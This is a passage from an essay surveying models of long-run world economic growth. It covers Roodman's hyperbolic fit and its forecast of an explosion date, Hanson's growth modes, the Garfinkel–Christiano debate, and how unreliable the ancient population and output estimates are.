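Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the series and mildly prefers the last one in the table. That version starts after the evolution of language, which let ideas spread in a new way, and uses one figure per decade after 1950 to reduce the influence of short booms and recessions.

| Data | B | Chance that a history never explodes, counted from the first year | Median explosion year, counted from 2019 |
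|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 98% | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 61% | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 15% | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 | Almost zero | 2047 |

The standard error of the preferred estimate of B is 0.05, and the 95 per cent range for the explosion year is 2047 plus or minus 16 years. Roodman's test rejects exponential growth in all four versions. Starting from the output of 2019, the chance of avoiding an explosion in the model is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make one possible but not certain.

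The value of B is close to that in earlier work on output. Korotayev and Malkov's quadratic hyperbola for GWP is the same equation with B equal to one half. But a similar B doesn't guarantee a similar date for the singularity, since their curve reached infinity in 2005.

Errors in the ancient figures also make little difference if they all run in the same direction. When Roodman lowered the whole series in proportion to its uncertainty, which cut the oldest figures by nearly two thirds, the median explosion date moved only to 2050. When he raised the series by the same factors, it moved only to 2043. The million-year series is a bigger problem, because 98 of 99 simulated histories that start a million years ago die out, which makes our ancestors' survival look like a fluke. Roodman allows that it may have been one, since only the survivors of such a history could write about it. He also thinks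 the equation may be too simple, which seems likelier, because it uses one set of constants to describe people both before and after they could speak.

Population is a harder test of the theory. Roodman shows mathematically that when inputs and output all feed one another, any that explode must do so at the same time. But the same equation fitted to world population gives a median explosion year of 2175, more than a century after the date for output. Falling birth rates presumably explain the delay, and they suggest that population and output are no longer part of a single accelerating process.

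### Where history departs from the equation

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. Roodman chose the model's constants to fit this one history, so its place near the middle is not surprising and should not be counted as a series of successful predictions. Successive points are not independent tests either, because an economy that is close to the median in 1500 will probably still be close to it in 1600.

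He therefore ran a stricter test, fitting the equation only to the data before a given date and simulating the next step. With data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile, so only one simulated history in twenty produced more. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years include the earlier surge. The four values since 1990 are all low. If the shocks were independent, high and low results would be mixed together. A formal test on the full fit also finds that they come in runs, a pattern that chance alone would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past. He and Ben Garfinkel, who doubts that history followed one accelerating curve, have argued over whether such runs mark separate eras.

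The misfits are easier to see in growth rates. In the table below, the middle column shows the rate the fitted equation gives for the output at the start of each period, and the last column shows the rate in the GWP series.

| Period | Growth rate from the equation | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
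| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The predicted and actual growth rates both rise over two thousand years, which is why the equation fits so well on a logarithmic graph. But in particular periods the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of two or three, and sometimes four. It is too high for most of the time before 1700, far too low during industrialisation, and too high again now.

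The recent gap counts so little against the equation because the model's random shocks are so large. For convenience, Roodman chose a form in which shocks grow with output even in percentage terms. His constants imply a typical shock of about half a per cent a year in 10,000 BCE and about 10 per cent a year in 2019, but in his own data, yearly growth between 1950 and 2019 ranged only from −0.7 to 7.3 per cent. Nine years of growth at 3.5 per cent instead of 6 would be unremarkable bad luck if 10 per cent shocks were normal, but with shocks of a realistic size it would be strong evidence that the equation no longer holds. Roodman acknowledges that the fixed form may misjudge the randomness of history, and readers can check this only because he modelled the errors explicitly.

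### Why steady growth is the special case

Besides fitting his model to historical data, Roodman argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, the economy reinvests part of its output in machines and buildings. The model produces steady growth because Solow assumed that the number of workers and the level of technology grow at fixed rates, which the model doesn't explain.

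In Roodman's model, output feeds every input. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is four times as large, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. The inputs triple, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Technology causes the acceleration because ideas are nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once.

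Steady growth almost never occurs in such a system. In Roodman's simulations, a small initial difference can determine whether an economy takes off or declines. Two simulated economies differed only in their initial stocks of technology, capital and skills, which were 0.03117 units in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first stagnated for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while the second never took off.

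### What he makes of an impossible infinity

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation is being used outside the conditions for which it holds, and he looks for what it leaves out. One omission is the years that inventions take to spread, since calculus represents them as a continuous stream that reaches everyone at once. These delays rule out infinite output, but output could still become enormous. Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible route to such growth.

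Roodman also adds the natural world, another omission from the model, as a stock of resources that sunlight replenishes by 0.1 per cent a year and that production depletes. At first the stock grows slowly, which helps the economy and brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then growing output uses up resources faster than they recover, the stock collapses, and output falls to zero. Roodman chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate the probability of collapse. It shows that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without output becoming infinite.

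The people in this model also never respond to what is happening. They keep investing the same shares of output while their resources disappear, whereas real people might switch to other sources of energy or use less. Roodman therefore takes the explosion and the collapse as signs that the human economy is unstable over the long run, and that output might one day shoot up, plunge or do one after the other. This is a much weaker claim than predicting a date for the explosion, and the evidence supports it better, because a growth rate that has changed so much before may change again. But almost every outcome except steady growth counts as instability, so the claim gives little help in predicting which one will happen.

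### Can the fit serve as a forecast?

An obvious objection is that growth has stopped accelerating. Roodman accepts that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future, but replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The present slowdown could be permanent or a pause of a century or so. He also finds the usual explanations of steady growth incomplete. Some economists attribute it to steady population growth, but in the United States population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at about the same pace. This is a fair reason not to treat steady growth as a law, but it is not evidence that acceleration will return.

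Ideas may also be getting harder to find. Roodman answers, much as Kremer's model implies, that a larger economy can pay for enough extra research to make up for this. Kremer's parameter φ is lower when ideas are harder to find. With Roodman's illustrative values for the other inputs, the economy can still explode as long as φ stays above −8. He reworks estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the United States from 1930 to 2015 and gets a φ of about −2, well above that limit.

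As in Kremer's model, that answer holds only while more output leads to more people, which is no longer true in rich countries. Roodman's model allows technology to discourage births, but output still raises population. His mathematics also covers a population that grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, although he does not work out this example. In that case, with the same illustrative values, growth explodes only if φ is above about −0.6. At −2, the economy settles into steady growth instead. So the reply about harder ideas fails where family size does not depend on output, unless output can buy a substitute for the missing people, such as machines able to do research.

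One weakness of the 2047 date is that the equation calculates growth from the level of output alone, not from how fast the economy is actually growing. For 2019 it gives about 7 per cent, whereas world output grew by 2.9 per cent that year, so the projection starts from a growth rate more than twice the actual one. If we put the actual rate into the formula for the time left and keep B at 0.55, the explosion moves from the 2040s to about 2080.

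The predicted explosion date also moves later as new data arrive. When Roodman stops the same series in 2000, the median explosion year is 2031, 31 years away. With data to 2019, the median is 2047, 28 years away, so the explosion is only three years closer after 19 years.

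## The case that history moved in steps and not along one curve

Roodman's equation underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it today, and its errors come in runs of the same sign. Sudden changes in the growth rate could produce such runs. The rate may have stayed roughly steady for thousands of years at a time and changed only a few times, above all when people took up farming and when they built modern industry. A hyperbola fitted to such a history would follow the overall rise even though growth followed no law of acceleration, and its singularity date would be meaningless.

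### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned this idea into a model. He took 54 estimates of GWP over two million years, most of which the economist Brad De Long had derived from population figures, and described them as the sum of several economies:

GWP = H + F + I

H, F and I stand for the hunting, farming and industrial economies, each of which grows at its own constant rate. Hanson calls each of these constant-rate patterns a growth mode. The growth rate of the total is the average of the three rates, weighted by each economy's share. A fast-growing economy hardly affects the total while it is tiny, but it keeps doubling at the same pace, and once it makes up most of the total, the total grows at close to its rate.

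A sum of three terms fitted visibly badly because it changes over too quickly. When an economy that doubles every 15 years overtakes one that doubles every 860 years, its share rises from 10 to 90 per cent in just under a century, and the actual acceleration took longer. Hanson first solved this by adding a fourth economy with a doubling time of 58 years, for which he had no clear interpretation. In the version he prefers, he went back to three and changed how an old economy x combines with a new economy y:

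GWP = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. The changeover is more sudden when a is larger and very slow when a is close to zero. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, his estimate is only 0.094, perhaps because the two helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for factories.

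| Growth mode | Doubling time (simple sum) | Largest from | Doubling time (CES version) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error is 1.8 per cent for the simple sum and 1.7 per cent for the CES version, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. But the growth modes have an advantage in this comparison, because both versions have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three.

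The CES version also fits recent growth badly. It gives the old and new economies equal weight in 2020, so growth that year should be halfway between their two rates, at 5.7 per cent a year on the way to 11.6 per cent. World output grew by 2.9 per cent in 2019. Hanson's preferred model of steady eras therefore implies that growth should be accelerating now, much as Roodman's does. The simple sum also does better on Hanson's own check. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the simple sum predicts that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century and the CES version predicts 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold.

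Roodman's more basic objection is that a sum of exponentials contains every later revolution from the start. Projected back from 1903 at one doubling every 15 years, the industrial economy would be about 10³⁸ times smaller in the year 1, far less than the output of one person. A real industry has to begin at some point. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In one variant, the number of chances to discover a new mode grows with the economy. That explanation keeps part of the feedback between population and technology, since new modes still arrive sooner in a bigger world, but the discoveries are few and large rather than a steady stream.

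### Growth before the Industrial Revolution

Hanson showed that steps can describe the record. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tests the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. His main alternative is a single jump in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Everyone agrees that growth is far faster now than in 1500, so choosing between the two accounts depends on whether the figures from before the jump already show acceleration.

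Garfinkel thinks Kremer's main regressions show very little because all of them include the modern period. Suppose population had grown by 0.05 per cent a year until 1750 and by 1 per cent afterwards. A regression over the whole period would still find that larger populations grow faster, even though growth never responded to population. In his view, the regressions show only that the growth rate has increased, which we already knew.

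Garfinkel ran his own regression on population figures up to 1700 to estimate B, the exponent that measures how strongly growth responds to population size. The uncertainty range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. Garfinkel gives this result little weight because he considers the ancient figures mostly unreliable.

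A single number shows how fragile they are. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a long reply to Garfinkel, agrees that the apparent acceleration before 1500 would not survive an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1. We can check this with Kremer's figures:

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
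| 255 million (half as many again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With the higher figure, growth slowed after the year 1. But Christiano points out that discarding these numbers also helps the case for the hyperbola, since growth between 1 and 1500 was slower than the curve predicts. Without them, neither side has much evidence from the period.

Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal, bones and other material that archaeologists can date, so the number of dated remains from each century gives a rough idea of how a region's population changed. In several regions, the counts show a distinct period of fast growth between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, but the timing differs from region to region. The archaeologists he cites usually attribute these surges to the start of intensive farming. Roodman calls this his favourite part of the work because it suggests that farming,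 like industry, brought separate accelerations to separate regions.

Christiano is more sceptical. He found that pairs of exponential curves often also fitted artificial histories in which growth was continuous but subject to random shocks. He also noticed that the supposed turning point was a different event in each region, sometimes long after farming had begun there, so researchers may have placed it wherever growth happened to speed up. Garfinkel concedes that this is possible and gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data cannot help decide between the two views. Settled farmers also leave different remains from people who move around, so a jump in the number of radiocarbon dates may partly reflect a new way of life.

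Even reliable regional surges would not show that the world as a whole grew in steps. If regions speed up at different times, their surges overlap and the world total can rise quite smoothly.

Irregular growth can also make the distant past look slower than it was. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares rates of change in human material culture, taken from the archaeological record, with biological rates. Both appear slower when researchers measure them over longer intervals. For example, a population that doubles and then halves within a thousand years shows no growth over the millennium. Older periods have longer gaps between observations, so change in the archaeological record would appear to speed up towards the present even if the underlying pace had stayed the same.

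### What Roodman and Christiano reply

Roodman thinks Garfinkel tested the wrong value, because a singularity depends on whether B is above 0. Garfinkel accepts that this is the more important question. His range excludes 1 but includes values such as 0.3, so his regression counts against the strictly proportional version of the hypothesis but leaves open whether growth before 1700 was superexponential.

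Roodman also defends Kremer's regressions. If growth had jumped once, a smooth curve would have errors of the same sign in neighbouring periods, and Kremer checked his errors for patterns. Garfinkel replies that he was criticising the main regressions, not those checks. Roodman does grant that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

Christiano argues mainly from simplicity. A model with many constants can take many shapes, so one of them will usually fit well even if the model is wrong. To allow for this, one has to spread the model's initial probability over all the values its constants could have, which leaves little for the version that fits best. Three exponentials need about twice as many constants as Roodman's equation. Christiano adds that the exponentials fit badly after 1500, when the data are better and growth kept accelerating for centuries.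 Hanson needs an unnamed fourth mode, which supports Christiano's point about the fit.

Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same. The exchange of crops after 1500 also makes the period harder to interpret, because potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused much of the population growth elsewhere. He thinks growth within each of the three eras was more likely irregular than neatly exponential, and that it stayed below a rough maximum, which rose when people began to live in a new way.

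He has historical reasons for expecting such limits. Foragers who move around can't accumulate much property, but farmers can clear land and keep draught animals. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. Christiano objects that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, because all of the differences would have to arise at about the same time. One answer is that some of the differences caused others. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them affordable to run.

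Garfinkel also finds it implausible that population could matter as much as Kremer's theory implies. If ideas get slightly harder to find as technology advances, the theory suggests that billions of hunter-gatherers would innovate faster than we do. Garfinkel admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman notes that economists' measure of technology includes institutions and culture, so Kremer's model does not leave them out. But the model assumes that they improve by the same rule as tools and crops, and there is much less evidence for that assumption.

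### One transition without a singularity

The case for steps would be more convincing with a theory of why growth changes speed. Unified growth theory, which the economist Oded Galor developed with David Weil and others, offers one for the change from stagnation to modern growth. It starts with the same feedback as Kremer's model but adds parents' decision about how to bring up their children.

Parents have limited time, and schooling takes some of it. In a simplified form,

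n × (q + e) = γ

where n is the number of children, q is the share of the parents' time that each child needs in any case, e is the extra share spent on that child's education, and γ (gamma) is the share they have for all their children. Suppose γ is 20 per cent and q is 5 per cent. Without education the parents can raise four children. If they spend another 5 per cent on educating each child, they can raise two.

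For most of history, technology changed so slowly that schooling brought little benefit, and parents used any extra income to raise more children. Population and the pace of invention therefore rose slowly together. Eventually technology changed fast enough to make old skills obsolete, and education became worth its cost. Educated people invented more, which made education more valuable still, so growth accelerated. At first families could afford both more children and more schooling, and population grew quickly. Later, parents chose to have fewer children and educate each one more, so birth rates fell.

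The singularity disappears because better technology no longer produces more people. Education cannot grow without limit either, since parents have limited time, and the model settles into steady growth in the long run. A slow, continuous build-up can thus lead to a fairly abrupt change without a sudden outside cause.

This weakens the contrast between smooth acceleration and steps. Galor's theory, like Kremer's, needs the pace of invention to rise before the Industrial Revolution, so firm proof that growth had been completely flat would count against both. The rise could be too small to show up in the available figures. Galor's theory explains only one transition, though, and it takes farming as given.

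Roodman complained that he knew of no simple theory that would generate growth in episodes, but archaeologists have a related model of repeated jumps. *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016) describes how some innovations could change the conditions under which later ones arise, which can produce abrupt shifts with smaller ones in between. The model deals with the number of cultural traits, such as types of tool, so applying it to GWP would require further assumptions.

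### What the Seshat database shows

Seshat, the database that Peter Turchin and his colleagues founded, records how individual societies changed. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) review studies based on it in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* and conclude that periods of apparent stasis alternate with rapid change. They think the most important cause of large changes is relations between states, including war, competition and the imitation of successful neighbours. Their conclusion supports the view that history moved in steps, at least for single societies.

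A test of 17 possible causes of social complexity also suggests that history moved in steps. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues compared more than 100,000 combinations of these causes. The best-supported combination was rising farm productivity and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. Such inventions spread in particular periods, so we would expect their effects to come in bursts.

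In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for stages in the development of 285 societies from 30 regions. Earlier researchers had reduced 51 variables to nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis to combine these into a single complexity score, which accounts for 77 per cent of the differences between societies. Shin and colleagues added the next most important score, which accounts for only 6 per cent. It rises when writing, texts and money develop faster than a society's size, and falls when size grows faster.

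The second score falls, rises and falls again as societies become more complex. It would show no trend if all nine characteristics grew in step. Societies first grow mainly in size. At a complexity score of about −2.5, which Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, writing and money begin to develop faster. At about −0.5, the Information Threshold, societies again grow mainly in size. The likely reason for this sequence is that a large state is hard to run without records, so a society that lacks them cannot grow much further.

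The result supports stages but only weakly supports sudden jumps. Shin and colleagues describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous", and they identified them mainly by looking at graphs. They also found two clusters of societies, one simple and one complex. They concluded that the gap between the clusters, which could suggest that societies jump from one stable type to another, was probably an artefact, partly because the records for different regions begin at different levels of complexity. *The two types of society* (2020) uses a different method and also finds a small number of recurring types, but it uses the same Seshat data, so the problem remains. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity in a recent review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, draw on Seshat.

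The speed of change varied greatly between places. Upper Egypt took about 1,500 years to gain two points of complexity, moving from near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BCE to near the Information Threshold around 2100 BCE. The Kansai region of Japan gained slightly more in the 200 years between 400 and 600 CE, when its rulers adopted Chinese script and fiscal policies. Borrowing from other societies can evidently speed up development.

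These findings cannot refute a smooth curve for the world, because the steps came at very different times in different regions. The Paris Basin was near the Scale Threshold around 400 BCE, and Iceland and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico were near it around 1000 CE, more than four thousand years after Upper Egypt. Steps so far apart largely average out in a world total. In addition, Seshat's records describe the size and organisation of states and stop before each region industrialised, so they do not cover the largest change in growth.

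### Whether another step could follow

Hanson saw the past steps as a reason to expect a future explosion in growth. In his CES version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He also counted an older mode, the growth of animal brains, in which the largest brain size doubled every 34 million years. If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

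These numbers are less precise than they look. The simple sum, fitted to the same data, gives a next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. The timing is even less certain. If each mode lasts until output has grown by about the same factor, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed by the time Hanson finished the paper. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

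Hanson's steps also rise along roughly the same slope as a hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times in the change to farming. Output doubled 7.6 times during the farming mode, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times in the change to industry. Dividing the growth-rate doublings by the output doublings gives a B of about 0.9 in each case, close to Kremer's value. Roodman points out that if the steps continued forever, each mode would be far shorter than the one before and infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Hanson doubts that this could happen, because growth would soon reach physical limits.

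Garfinkel is more cautious but does not rule out another jump. The growth rate has risen sharply twice, and he thinks a forecast based on this alone should put the chance of at least one more rise above 50 per cent. The estimate has no deadline, so it allows for a jump in 2040 or in 5000. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that a history of separate modes would weaken the case for explosive growth this century without removing it. It also acknowledges that there are no strong reasons to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern.

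Productivity figures suggest that growth might slow between steps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He found that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A gain of 1 unit a year is 2 per cent growth when productivity is 50, but only 1 per cent when it reaches 100. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that this pattern fits better than exponential growth across countries and periods. On this account, percentage growth declines until something raises the yearly gain again, and the earlier increases are too few and too irregularly spaced to predict when that will happen.

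## How reliable the figures for the distant past are

The choice between one curve and several steps depends mostly on growth before 1800, when nobody counted most of the world's people. Researchers on both sides use the same few tables of population and output. Compilers often filled gaps in these tables by assuming that growth was smooth, that similar countries grew at the same rate, or that most people lived near subsistence. A curve fitted to such figures may partly reflect these assumptions.

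### Where the population figures come from

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth. Where good records exist, demographers can estimate earlier populations. For England and Wales, the historians Wrigley and Schofield started from the census of 1841 and used estimates of births, deaths and migration to calculate the population in every year back to 1541. China also has usable records from earlier centuries, but few other places do. Genetic and archaeological evidence, including radiocarbon dates, is too patchy to give world totals, so all six population series compared in What We Owe the Future rely on educated guesses.

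The most influential series is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. Kremer, Maddison and Roodman all used it. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), Guinnane examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. They admitted having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and no basis for a calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but gave figures for both. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their figures go back to 400 BCE.

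Where researchers had no evidence of a country's population, they often estimated how many people the local economy could have supported, or borrowed the growth rate of a similar country. Afghanistan's estimated population, for example, is exactly half of Iran's in every year before 1900. In 35 per cent of countries, the estimated population grows by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

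McEvedy and Jones also expected growth to be smooth. They put the world's population in the year 1 about 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000, and defended their estimate partly on the grounds that it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". The smooth rise in their series therefore partly reflects their own expectation.

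The figures for earlier periods are weaker still. Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* The numbers look like the product of a simple rule, since population roughly doubles every thousand years, from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 14, 27 and then 50 million. McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of present-day gorillas. Hanson preferred a different estimate for the early Stone Age, half a million people, but Roodman found that multiplying the area and density behind it gives almost 10 million.

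Other series provide little check. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and "extended it into the past". HYDE, a Dutch database that climate researchers use, is almost identical to McEvedy and Jones until the mid-twentieth century, according to What We Owe the Future. The United Nations published a table in 1999 going back to the year 1, but Toby Newberry, who wrote the What We Owe the Future survey, could not find out where its early figures came from. Even for the years after 1800, Gapminder, a Swedish organisation that compiles statistics, acknowledges including very rough estimates and a few guesses. The United Nations' figures from 1950 onwards are much more reliable, although in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time still differed by up to 15 per cent.

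Authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for a century, so agreement between estimates is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998), De Long chose Kremer's population series and remarked that almost any other would have given the same result. He added that this did not mean the estimates were correct, "just that they are the same".

### How far the estimates differ

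The U.S. Census Bureau has put the main published estimates side by side. The last column below gives the population according to the simplified hyperbola, 215,000/(2027 − t).

| Year | Published range (millions) | McEvedy and Jones | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1–10 | 4 | 18 |
| 1 | 170–400 | 170 | 106 |
| 1500 | 425–540 | 425 | 408 |

The pure hyperbola lies above every estimate for 10,000 BCE and well below every estimate for the year 1. The data are poor, but they are good enough to show that the curve does not fit the 11,500 years before 1500, even though it fits the five centuries since then closely.

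Population figures for the distant past are not good enough to show whether growth was accelerating before 1500. McEvedy and Jones give the lowest published figure for the year 1, which makes growth look slower before that year and faster after it. The next table starts each series from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. Its last column shows how many people would have to have been alive in 10,000 BCE if growth had always been as fast as it was between 1 and 1500. This adapts an argument by Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration.

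| Series | Year 1 (millions) | 1500 (millions) | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 | People in 10,000 BCE if growth was steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 425 | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.4 million |
| Biraben | 255 | 460 | 0.042% | 0.039% | 5 million |
| United Nations (1999) | 300 | 500 | 0.043% | 0.034% | 10 million |

With McEvedy and Jones's figures, steady growth would require fewer than half a million people in 10,000 BCE. That is below every published estimate, so growth must have accelerated. With Biraben's figures, steady growth would require 5 million, which is close to the usual estimate, so there is no sign of acceleration. Biraben's figure for the year 1 is exactly one and a half times McEvedy and Jones's, and Christiano agreed that an error of that size would be enough to change the conclusion.

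Comparing the two growth rates with the typical population in each period gives a rough value of B, the exponent that measures how strongly growth responds to size. B is about 0.2 for McEvedy and Jones, zero for Biraben and −0.1 for the United Nations. The McEvedy and Jones value falls to 0.06 if the starting population is changed to 1 million and rises to 0.4 if it is changed to 10 million. All these values are below the 0.55 that Roodman prefers for output and far below Kremer's 1, but each depends on only two growth rates.

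### How economists reconstruct output

GWP is population multiplied by income per person, and for most of history nobody measured income either. Angus Maddison, whose estimates almost everyone uses, put average annual income at 467 dollars in the year 1, 453 in 1000 and 566 in 1500, in 1990 prices. According to De Long, Maddison preferred to assume that from 1500 to 1820 income stayed constant in Asia and Africa and grew by 0.1 per cent a year in Latin America and eastern Europe and 0.2 per cent in western Europe.

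Because income per person changed so little in these estimates, the early output curve largely repeats the population curve. Roodman sets income per person at 400 dollars in 10,000 BCE and uses Maddison's figures from the year 1. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, output doubles about 7.2 times, and population growth accounts for 6.7 of those doublings. Roodman gets almost the same B when he fits his equation to population and to output, but for the period before 1500 he is fitting nearly the same data twice.

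One of De Long's three series holds income per person at 115 dollars in every year up to 1500. Its output figures for those years are therefore the population figures multiplied by 115, and any curve that fits one set fits the other equally well.

His preferred series is circular in a less obvious way. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when incomes were higher. Each additional percentage point of annual growth went with an extra 1,165 dollars of income per person. He assumed that the same relationship had held throughout history and used it to calculate past incomes from population growth:

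income per person = m + k × (growth rate of population)

Here m is the income at which population stays constant, and k is the size of the effect. If population follows a hyperbola, its growth rate is N/C. Putting this into the equation and multiplying by N gives

GWP = mN + (k/C)N²

This has the same form as the equation for GWP in Korotayev and Malkov's compact model, where output is subsistence plus a surplus proportional to the square of population. Testing that model on De Long's early figures would therefore support it whether or not it was true. Korotayev and Malkov used Maddison's figures instead, so their fit avoids this particular problem. But De Long's figures were the main source for Hanson's growth modes, and Roodman names two other studies that fitted hyperbolic curves to them.

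The two methods can differ even on whether income rose or fell. Maddison estimates that it fell by 3 per cent between the years 1 and 1000, while De Long estimates that it rose by 22 per cent. Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so in his series the average person becomes slightly poorer between 1300 and 1400. But historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death, because the survivors had more land each.

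De Long's preferred series also multiplies the growth of income since 1800 by four, because about three quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He calls the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. World output grew about 2,200-fold between the years 1 and 2000 with the adjustment, and about 560-fold without it. Roodman leaves it out because goods also improved before 1800 and nobody knows by how much.

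Later research has improved parts of this record. When Maddison revised his population figures in 2001, he doubled the estimate for Peru in the year 1000 and more than doubled the one for the territory of the United States in 1500. But Guinnane finds that Maddison kept 77 per cent of McEvedy and Jones's country figures for 1000 and 60 per cent of those for 1500. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised incomes in western Europe. It now covers France well from 1280 onwards, thanks to a study of wages and prices that drew on records of building work at Chartres Cathedral. Because these revisions cover only some regions, Roodman still used Maddison's world totals from 2010.

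### What happens to the fits when the data change

Errors in these tables can affect published results. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that the arrival of the potato raised population growth in the Old World. McEvedy and Jones give only twelve regional figures for Africa, so the figures for about three quarters of the African countries in that study came from dividing up a regional figure. When Guinnane removed those countries, the effect of the potato was no longer statistically significant.

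The growth models use world totals, which are less sensitive to errors in any one region. Roodman raised and lowered his whole series by HYDE's error ranges, which are 100 per cent in either direction for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for the year 1, 25 per cent for 1700 and 5 per cent for 1900. Raising the series more than doubles output in the year 1 but increases B only from 0.55 to 0.62. Lowering it reduces B to 0.49. Replacing Maddison's incomes with De Long's, in a series that stops in 2000, reduces B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moves the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022.

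These changes are small, which is good evidence that Roodman's date does not depend on a guess about the ancient world. But if doubling output in the year 1 barely changes the fitted curve, the ancient figures cannot be contributing much to it. The value of B then mainly reflects how growth rose after 1500, and the twelve thousand years of data support the equation less than their length suggests.

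The choice of period matters much more than the choice of series. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted world population using HYDE up to 1799 and Gapminder and modern statistics after that. His equation adds a constant rate to the hyperbolic one:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

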